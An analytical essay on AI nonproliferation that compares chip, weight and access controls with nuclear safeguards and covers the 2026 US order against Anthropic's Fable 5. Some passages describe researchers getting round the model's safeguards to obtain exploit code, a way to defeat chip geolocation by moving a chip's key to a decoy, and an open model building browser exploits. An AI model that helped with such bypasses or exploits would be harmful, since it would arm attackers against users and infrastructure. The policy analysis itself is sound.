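The NPT's members meet about every five years to review it. The 2026 conference ended in May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) attributes the failure to a dispute between the United States and Iran. The United States insisted that the text criticise Iran. Iran refused, and complained that the text no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Russia had blocked agreement in 2022 and the United States in 2015. Daryl Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, says that members still strongly support the treaty in words but do too little to carry it out.

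The loss of inspections in Iran is more serious than a failed conference, which leaves everyone's legal duties in place. Before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA calculated that the country had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to about 60%. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports the agency's estimate that this stock could supply up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. That matches the stock's uranium-235 content of about 265 kg, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

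Inspectors should check such material every month, but the IAEA has been unable to verify it since the June 2025 attack. Since then, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station. A second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* reports that the agency doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan, or whether it contains nuclear material. The IAEA said in a report of 13 November, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some material.

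Iran says it will not readmit inspectors while the United States threatens to attack again, and one of its deputy foreign ministers suggested that the IAEA probably wanted to find out how well the American bombs had worked. Both are convenient excuses, but a country under attack has reason to worry about who might learn what inspectors see. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council in October that the agency had seen no attempt to rebuild the damaged sites. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't establish where the uranium is.

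The strikes caused the IAEA to lose track of the size of Iran's stockpile, though their defenders can argue that they set back a programme that inspections had only measured. The strikes also strengthened the Iranians who want a bomb. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the supreme leader, urged the government to consider leaving the NPT, according to The Insider's *AP*. Iran would need to give only three months' notice, after which the treaty would no longer require it to let inspectors back in.

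## What would a nonproliferation policy for AI consist of?

Inspectors in Iran are looking for a few hundred kilograms of uranium. A policy to limit the spread of AI also needs something that officials can count and guard. Its supporters usually propose three things: the chips that train and run models, the model weights, and access to the finished models. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Frontier AI will let small groups, or even individuals, cause catastrophic harm.
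2. Some of them will try.
3. Society's defences are not ready for such attacks.
4. Therefore, governments should limit who can get these capabilities.

The evidence for premise 1 is good for cyberattacks but much weaker for biological weapons, at least when the attackers are beginners. The case of Aum Shinrikyo is enough to establish premise 2. Whether premise 3 holds depends on the type of attack. A software company can often fix a flaw within days, but a new vaccine would probably arrive after a pandemic had spread worldwide.

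Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if limits would also work and prevent more harm than they caused. Someone could accept the three premises and still prefer to put the effort into better defences, as Buterin mostly does.

Limiting how many people can use a model could lower the risk of a mass killing, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 million people can use a model, one in ten million of them wants to commit a mass killing, and the model gives each of those people a 5% chance of success. That makes ten attackers, and about a 40% chance that at least one succeeds. If only 100,000 people could use the model, the chance would fall to about 0.05%, even if nobody checked who they were. But this assumes that the people shut out have no substitute, such as an open-weight model that can do the same job.

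Even temporary limits can be worthwhile. Some researchers use the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability. Defenders can use that time to repair software or stockpile protective equipment, so a two-year delay could be valuable if they make those preparations.

### Whom to keep out

Nonproliferation can mean three policies. The most modest is to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, which almost every government wants. Another is to keep it from a rival state, which the rival will resist. The most ambitious is to keep it from everyone, including the government that proposes the policy. A tool that suits one policy may be useless for another. A chip embargo against China doesn't stop an American from downloading a model at home, and checks on customers' identities won't stop a foreign intelligence agency from stealing the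 weights.

The fullest plan for the modest version is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They expect the United States and China to deter each other, because each could sabotage any AI project that threatened to give the other lasting dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

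Deterrence works on a government that has data centres to lose, but not on a cult. Hendrycks and colleagues would therefore limit the capabilities of "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, instead of relying on threats. They would rather have the superpowers compete in making chips and drones than try to deny capable AI to China.

### Tracking the chips

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. They report a correlation of over 95% between the compute that went into a model and its performance on standard tests. Chips are also easier for officials to count than ideas are, because they are physical objects, few companies can make them, and most sit in large data centres.

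Anyone selling high-end chips would apply for a licence that identified the chips, the buyer and any planned resale. In the United States, the application would go to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which already runs export controls. Sellers with a good record could skip the application if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres, and between visits tamper-evident cameras would show that the chips were still there. Broken chips would also need verified disposal, so that nobody could record them as scrapped and then sell them.

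Updates to a chip's firmware, the built-in software that runs the hardware, could do some of the checking. Several servers at known locations can work out roughly where a chip is by sending it a signal and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so if a signal from a server in Singapore reaches the chip and back within four milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 km away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so a chip in Shanghai could not pass for one in Singapore. The method fails if the smuggler extracts the chip's secret key and puts it in a decoy left in Singapore.

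Chips could also be designed to need regular permission to keep working, or to connect only to chips on an approved list. Separate permissions would let whoever issued them switch off a competitor's chips, which is a lot of power to give one government. The single worldwide authorisation that Buterin wanted would not allow this.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that these measures would be imperfect and aim only to reduce the number of working chips that smugglers obtain. A more basic problem is that their correlation concerns the compute needed to train a good model. Running a finished model takes far less, so a group with stolen or downloaded weights might need only a handful of chips, too few for any inspector to notice they were missing.

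### American chip rules in 2026

The United States already restricts chip exports, mainly to hold back China rather than terrorists. Its early rules stopped Chinese companies from buying the best chips but apparently not from renting them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers.

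In November 2026 BIS issued an interim rule restricting remote access to advanced AI chips. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The rule also covers companies from other countries under American arms embargoes. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that it can also reach chips already installed abroad, if the data centre later starts renting them to such a company.

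An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 training operations a second and might achieve 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 750 of them would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, California's threshold for a frontier model. The limit therefore lets a Chinese company rent enough computing to run models but not to train a leading one. It applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres, so a company could perhaps rent 700 chips from each of ten operators, though using them all for one training run would presumably count as linking the data centres.

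The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States. The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a Biden-era system of worldwide controls that the government never enforced.

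Much of the enforcement falls on exporters, who have to find out who owns their customers' customers. Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, shows how hard that can be. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce agents spent months investigating it for suspected smuggling before the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025. Commerce put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist only on 23 November 2026. By then the company was at the centre of a scandal over which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had briefly lost his job.

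American policy has also been inconsistent. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, including 150,000 for Tencent, which is now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. If those were H200s, they would provide about 200 times the amount of rented computing that now requires a licence. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since stopped H200 sales to China.

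The government seems divided. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the November rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign of disagreement between agencies. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and companies relied on that advice. It now maintains that renting restricted chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023.

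Congress may soon go further. In early December its leaders agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. One would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. The package would also restrict chipmaking equipment and require a way to tell which country an exported chip has gone to, much as Hendrycks and colleagues want. None of the bills had become law by 4 December.

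### Guarding the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't need the thousands of chips that trained it. Each of RAND's five security levels should probably stop a different range of attackers.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | RAND's example of their resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
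| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal staff | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading spy agencies | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the best spy agencies | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Hendrycks and colleagues aim for roughly the third level. Developers would give only employees who need the weights access to them, and would watch for insiders who might leak them out of conviction. Governments would require test break-ins, share intelligence about hackers, and change employment law to allow stricter background checks. Developers might also announce, truthfully or not, that they had hidden flaws in their weights, to make a thief wary of using them. That could also worry a customer like the Pentagon, which already feared hidden behaviour in Claude.

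Hendrycks and colleagues think it is implausible to protect models from theft by superpowers. Doing so would take years of extreme effort, and American companies would lose much of their talent, since Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most of them. They would consider China stealing a model bad but survivable. They worry more about publication, because nobody can recall a published model and terrorists are more likely than governments to use one to make a bioweapon. They therefore want an international agreement that nobody will release the weights of a model as capable as an expert virologist.

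Concentrating on the worse danger makes sense, but theft by a state can lead to publication. A government that steals the weights may guard them badly, or a scientist with A.Q. Khan's motives may sell them. RAND's security levels also describe human attackers with given resources. A small gang using an AI model that can take over a corporate network by itself may be able to do what used to take a much larger team, so security that is adequate this year may not be next year.

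### Safeguards and selected customers

Controls on chips and weights don't stop a paying customer from asking a model for help with a pathogen. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to use several layers of safeguards against such misuse: filters, identity checks, monitoring, training the model to refuse, and "circuit breakers", which interrupt the model when its internal activity suggests that it is working on a weapon.

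If each of five layers missed one harmful request in five and the layers failed independently, only about one harmful request in 3,000 would get through. But failures may not be independent, since a request that looks like ordinary debugging can get past both the model and the filters. An attacker can also keep trying, and someone who made 3,000 attempts at those odds would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Checking customers' identities helps because a banned customer can't simply open another account.

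The developer would run the safeguards and governments would test them, partly because much of what evaluators need to know about weapons is classified. Hendrycks and colleagues reject licensing, arguing that good practice changes every year and most agencies couldn't keep up. They would instead presume a developer partly responsible if someone used its model to cause serious harm. But the developer might be unable to pay for the damage after a catastrophe.

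Identity checks also let a developer give different customers different abilities, so a virologist could get help that an anonymous account could not. In a staged release, the developer starts with a small group and admits more people as it gains confidence in the safeguards. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, access to its Mythos models to find and fix software flaws. OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak, through which it planned in September 2026 to offer wider access to its models with looser cyber safeguards.

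These schemes are a form of nonproliferation run by private companies. Anthropic and OpenAI decide who counts as a trustworthy defender, and an organisation they turn away has no obvious right of appeal. Their choice of partners also has commercial consequences, since Google makes competing models and sells Anthropic cloud computing. Most libertarians would not object, because they think a seller may choose its customers. The arrangement is harder to defend to a small hospital left exposed when attackers get similar tools first. In June 2026 the US government decided that it also wanted a say in these decisions.

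### The order against Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few Glasswing partners. A week earlier, President Trump had issued an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between the government and AI companies on new models.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the requirement the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both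 models off for everyone.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials feared foreigners could get Mythos's abilities through the public product. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, but Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, would not confirm this. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global, adding that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When pressed, he said the assessment was the job of another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

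Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow technique. The company had reviewed a demonstration that turned up a few minor, already known flaws. It argued that requiring every AI company to withdraw products over such findings would halt all new frontier models. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a fair and transparent process.

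Anthropic then tried to reproduce Amazon's results with other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the order denied foreigners something they could already get from a Chinese company. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result because it wanted to restore its product, but its tests are specific enough for others to repeat, and the government published nothing comparable.

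The legal basis was also uncertain. Just Security explains that Commerce regularly sends private letters of this kind to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But Fable users receive only answers to their questions, not the weights or the code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The letter also applied to Canadians, although the regulation it relied on concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

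Commerce could reply that access eventually gives away the technology, because a foreign developer can train a copy of a model on a large number of its answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. The same regulations don't count it as an export to give a foreigner in the United States a program's object code (the version a computer runs), even though an expert can laboriously work back from it to the source code. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

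On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, exempted some organisations from the order. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than the public version, therefore came back first, for selected organisations that run critical infrastructure, while the public version stayed off. This makes sense if the government cared mainly about who the users were. The White House also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners at first. OpenAI agreed, but said this should not become the long-term default.

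Commerce lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, faster reports of serious bypasses, and computing power for government tests. It also began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The scale is based on how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find.

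The episode shows that a government can withdraw a closed model from the whole world within hours, which no treaty could do. If the bypass had unlocked all of Mythos's abilities, two weeks of consultation beforehand would have been far too slow. An official who hears that a three-day-old model may be unsafe has some reason to stop it first and investigate afterwards, especially if the order is reversible, as this one was.

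But that argument supports a short emergency order with a prompt review, and this order lasted 18 days. The public learned its contents only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June. There was no hearing, and the government never showed publicly that Fable was more dangerous than models it left alone. Anthropic says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which Kessler had credited with the assessment, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

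Nationality was also a poor test of danger. As written, the order let an American criminal keep using Fable but stopped a Canadian engineer at Anthropic from working on its safeguards. It resembled a policy against rival states, although it was prompted by the fear that anyone might misuse the public product.

### An agency, a treaty and a ban

An American order can't control a model that a Chinese company runs or publishes, so some proposals draw on the international institutions that governments built for nuclear energy. Belfield suggests an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, that would share the technology's benefits and check that members followed safety rules. It would grow out of the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up, starting with joint tests of frontier models and moving on to monitoring and trial inspections of data centres.

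Belfield would back the agency with a Secure Chips Agreement, his equivalent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries could import the most advanced chips only if the agency certified that they regulated frontier AI properly. Each of these chips would have a unique number in a registry, and auditors would trace its owners and check a random sample of chips. Later chips would include technical controls. He thinks this could work because chipmaking is concentrated. Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while the specialised goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls have between six and 59 manufacturers each.

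This bargain resembles the NPT's. It would be difficult to offer to China now because American rules withhold the best chips from China however safely it regulates AI. Washington would have to agree to sell them to a rival that passed inspection. Belfield also says his proposals would be much less attractive if developers found ways to train frontier models with far less computing power or across many scattered sites.

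The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, wants to stop everyone from building superintelligence with present methods, because it believes the result would probably kill all of humanity, whoever built it. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft agreement, to be led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s, at the same 40% efficiency, would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations.

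According to Belfield, training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. The MIRI draft would forbid training new models with even a twentieth of that compute. It would also prohibit research that makes training more efficient, because developers could otherwise keep building better models within a fixed compute limit. People could keep using existing AI that the parties considered safe.

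The draft makes sense if the main danger is an AI that nobody can control, because it then matters little which country builds it. It is less suited to protecting against terrorists, because it would halt a lot of harmless work, and models trained before the ban might already be able to help an attacker. Its drafters concede that the political will for it doesn't yet exist. Each superpower would also need to be confident that the other had stopped, which is the trust dilemma Katzke and Futerman describe.

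An agreement about terrorists alone would be easier to reach, because neither superpower would have to give up its lead. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that after the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped secure Russia's loose uranium and chemical weapons out of self-interest. They think the United States could encourage China to guard its AI chips for the same reason. In September 2026, the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI, as Axios reported. A channel could help after an attack, but preventing an attack would also require keeping dangerous model weights off the internet. Companies in both countries now publish weights freely, so each government would have to be willing to restrict its own companies.

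## Where does the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons hold, and where does it fail?

Nuclear controls depended on several physical facts about bombs, and AI shares only some of them. For example, plutonium can't be copied, but once a company publishes a model's weights, everyone who downloads them has a copy.

| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | Is AI similar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Thousands of advanced chips for training, far fewer for running a finished model | For training only |
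| Few suppliers | A few countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants | One to three companies at many steps of chipmaking, and a handful of frontier developers | Yes |
| Production that outsiders can detect | Reactors, enrichment plants and traces of material | Large data centres, but little outward sign of what they compute | Partly |
| A line between civil and military use | Blurred, but bombs need material that most power stations don't | The same model does both | No |
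| Copying | Every bomb needs its own material | A copy costs almost nothing | No |
| Cost over time | The material needed for a bomb has changed little | The compute needed for a given ability falls several times a year | No |

### Chips and uranium

The comparison holds best for training. Klyman and Piliero point out that a bomb and a large AI model both need physical inputs that few actors have, and that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. A government that wanted to limit how many organisations could train a frontier model would therefore have physical inputs it could count.

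The comparison fails once a model has been trained. The model can then be copied without further training, whereas each additional bomb needs its own plutonium. A model file can also cross a border unnoticed, while intelligence agencies have a good chance of noticing when reactors, centrifuges and nuclear scientists do.

Inspectors would also learn less from visiting a data centre than from visiting a uranium enrichment plant. A swab from a centrifuge hall can reveal how far a country has enriched its uranium. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but the chips look the same whether people are using them to design medicines or to attack banks.

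Civil and military nuclear technology also overlap, but inspectors can measure uranium enrichment and object when it passes an agreed level. Klyman and Piliero give the example of an AI system that helps scientists make new drugs and could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. No measurement of the model itself would distinguish the two uses.

AI also differs from nuclear technology in who developed it. Congress could make nuclear technology a government monopoly in 1946 because hardly anyone outside the government had any. In 2023, companies built 51 notable AI models and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero. A government that tried to monopolise AI now would be taking it away from businesses with paying customers. It would also have to act on a forecast, because AI has not caused a disaster like Hiroshima that would persuade everyone of the danger.

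Klyman and Piliero would therefore copy agreements that limit what states do with a technology, such as the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. That agreement let both navies keep their ships but restrained dangerous manoeuvres and required advance notice of them. The United States and China could similarly notify each other of AI incidents or large training runs. Such agreements make sense for two governments that want to avoid a war, but they would not restrain a group such as a cult, which would not sign one.

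### Why an old ability is harder to control than a new one

The most serious objection to AI nonproliferation concerns cost. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, raises it in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a reply to Hendrycks and colleagues. She accepts their premises about the danger but rejects the conclusion that dangerous models should be kept out of circulation indefinitely.

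Toner distinguishes two policy targets. A frontier target covers only the most advanced systems of the day. Training those systems costs more every year, so the number of organisations to watch stays small. A fixed-capability target covers any model with a particular ability, such as being able to help a novice make smallpox, however old or cheap the model is. Developing that ability may be extremely expensive the first time, but the cost then falls quickly.

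Preventing terrorist misuse requires limits on every model above a fixed level of capability, not only on the most advanced models at any given time. Someone who wants to make smallpox needs only a model that is good enough to help, and next year's cheap model may be as good as this year's best.

Toner shows what this does to a control regime by imagining that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking, along with the required level of enrichment. At first, inspectors could watch the big enrichment plants. Later they would have to watch small workshops. Eventually they would suspect anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. The inspections would become more invasive while catching a smaller share of the people making bombs.

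Some nuclear technology has become cheaper. Gas centrifuges use roughly a fiftieth of the electricity that older gaseous diffusion plants needed for the same enrichment, and they are easier to hide, which helped A.Q. Khan's customers. But a bomb still needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, a minimum set by physics. Nobody has found a comparable minimum for the compute needed to train a model with a given ability.

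### How fast does the cost fall?

Suppose an ability costs $100 million when a developer first achieves it, and the cost then falls by a factor of r every year. It reaches $1 million after ln(100) / ln(r) years. The table also shows when the cost would reach $10,000, which an individual could afford.

| Yearly fall in cost | Years to reach $1 million | Years to reach $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 8.4 |
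| 6 times | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 16 times | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 2.2 |

All four rates come from research on training compute, so the times in the table are calculated at a constant price per unit of compute. Cheaper chips would shorten them.

The rate of 6 comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks to put all the models on one scale of capability, and then assumed that

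C = k × ln(F) + b,

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute and b measures how good the training methods and data are. From three generations of Meta's Llama models, they estimated that k is about 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. A developer who wanted the same capability a year later could therefore let ln(F) fall by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77, which means using roughly a sixth of the compute.

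That figure is very uncertain because it depends heavily on k. Ho and colleagues get a yearly fall by a factor of about 4 using Llama 2 alone and about 20 using Llama 3.1 alone. Their full range is 1 to 50, where 1 means no fall.

The other rates appear in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The rate of 3 is an older estimate based on models from 2012 to 2023, and it covers only pretraining. For 2023 to 2025, MIRI measured how quickly the least compute needed to reach each of several scores on an index of general ability had fallen. The median fall was 16 times a year, and a weighted average gave about 60. The author forecast 20 times for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200.

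Readers of the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* found weaknesses in the method. The estimated rate of progress for individual scores ranged from about 2 times a year to about 30,000 times a year, a spread that makes the measurement hard to trust. Developers also tune newer models to do well on popular benchmarks, so a cheap new model may be less capable than its score implies. But the main critic agreed that an estimate of 3 times a year was too low, and expected the compute needed for one high score to fall by a factor of about 13 over the next year.

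Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* similarly argues that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of several each year, and possibly by ten or more. It adds that much of the gain may come from better training data instead of better algorithms. If developers get some of that data from the answers of leading models, closing off access to those models could slow the decline, though probably not stop it.

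Even a sixfold annual fall in the computation needed to train a given model would quickly undermine a fixed limit. The American rule of November 2026 lets a Chinese company rent the equivalent of about 750 H100 chips. Those chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, California's threshold for a frontier model. After 2.6 years, developers could train an equally capable model with 10^24 operations, which the same chips could perform in under six weeks. To keep the rule as strict as it was, officials would have to cut the limit to seven or eight chips, which would restrict many university laboratories and small businesses.

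MIRI's proposed ban on research that makes training more efficient would answer Toner's objection, but it means policing what people discover and publish.

### How soon can anyone download it?

A terrorist group doesn't have to train its own model if someone else publishes one. By Epoch AI's measure, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Epoch calculated the lag for each day by counting back from that day to the last date when no closed model was clearly better than the best open one. The average rises to six months if the open model's estimated score has to be higher than the closed model's. Epoch had earlier estimated a three-month lag for January 2023 to October 2025.

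These figures may understate the gap between open and closed models. Developers of open models seem to tune them more aggressively to public tests, and closed companies don't always release their best models, so Epoch can't count all of them. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones that developers can't prepare for, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

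For misuse, open models' lag behind closed ones in dangerous abilities matters more than their lag in general ability. In July 2026, AISI reported that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. The lag was therefore four to seven months, down from the six to ten AISI had measured for earlier open models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, also matched older closed systems, and that both Chinese models are much cheaper to run.

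CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 "still significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. The two findings are compatible, because AI capabilities can change a lot in a few months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag of GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months, so it isn't clear that the gap is still closing. With a lag of that length, an ability that appeared in April 2026, when Mythos Preview became the first model to take over AISI's simulated network, would be available in a downloadable model by about November.

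Epoch AI also tested whether GLM-5.3 could use Firefox's security fixes to build attacks. Firefox's developers publish the code of a fix before the updated browser reaches users, and an attacker can work backwards from the fix to the flaw. GLM-5.3 did this for six releases, producing attacks that needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 each. An attacker using a downloaded model would face no filter or identity check.

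The lag and the falling cost are separate problems, although people often confuse them. If costs fall sixfold each year, a model that cost $100 million would still cost about $41 million to reproduce six months later. Few terrorists have that much money. They can get the ability so soon because a company has paid to develop the model and then given it away.

Only a few companies, most of them Chinese, publish models this close to the frontier. If all of them held back their most dangerous models, and nobody stole the weights, terrorists would have to wait until they could afford to train their own. If the cost of training falls 3- to 16-fold a year, as in the table, it would reach $1 million in 1.7 to 4.2 years. An agreement not to publish could therefore delay terrorists for much longer than we would expect from the present lag, though it could not last for ever.

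### Adaptation buffers

Toner instead proposes making full use of the adaptation buffer, the period before a dangerous ability becomes widely available, when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Against cyberattacks, defenders can teach the people who run power grids and hospitals what to expect, build the latest models' skills into ordinary security software, and plan how the economy would recover from a large attack. Against pandemics, they can screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment, watch for outbreaks, and develop drugs that work against many viruses at once. Toner says she is no expert in either field and offers these only as a sketch.

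Delaying the spread of the ability lengthens the buffer, and Toner supports limited measures to do this. She sees value in developers keeping new frontier models private for the months or years before open equivalents appear. Seeing the ability coming sooner also lengthens the buffer, for example by testing whether models help novices with laboratory work. When she wrote, she thought the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningful help.

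The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit to beginners from mid-2025 models, so that warning may have been early. An early warning does little harm if it leads to a stockpile of masks, which would also be useful in a natural pandemic, but it does more harm if it leads a government to ban a useful model.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives a more systematic way to choose defences. It traces harm through five stages: someone develops an ability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Controls on chips, weights and customers act on the first two stages. Adaptation assumes the ability will spread and acts on the other three, by avoiding the dangerous use, defending against the first harm, or remedying the wider damage.

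The middle column below follows their discussion of attacks on infrastructure. The last column applies the same scheme to an engineered virus.

| | Cyberattack on a power grid | Engineered virus |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Detect intruders early, and cooperate across borders to prosecute them | Screen orders for DNA |
| Defence | Use AI to find and repair flaws | Filter indoor air and distribute masks |
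| Remedy | Give hospitals backup power, and practise restarting the grid | Detect the outbreak and produce a vaccine quickly |

Society would have to identify each new danger, choose a response, carry it out, and check that it worked. Bernardi and colleagues call the capacity to keep doing this "resilience". They point out that society took decades to act against smoking after people understood the harm. A buffer of four to seven months leaves much less time, so institutions would need money and plans before a particular threat appears.

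They present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI. Controls become harder to enforce as more organisations can afford to train a dangerous model, and some developers will always leave out safeguards. In 2020, the computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that, which would mean the cost had fallen to about a third each year.

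Like Toner, Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, think cheap open models make nuclear-style inspections insufficient. They suggest instead a global tax on AI products that rises with how much a model could help weapon makers, with deductions for developers who build tools against proliferation. This would at least make publishing a dangerous model expensive. But an attacker who downloads an untaxed copy pays nothing, and the tax would work only if every country where developers publish models joined.

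### Resilience and extraordinary measures

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a broader case for resilience in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They are answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify extraordinary government action. They give three marks by which to recognise such action:

- It is precautionary, restricting people because of harm that has not yet happened.
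- It restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal processes of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

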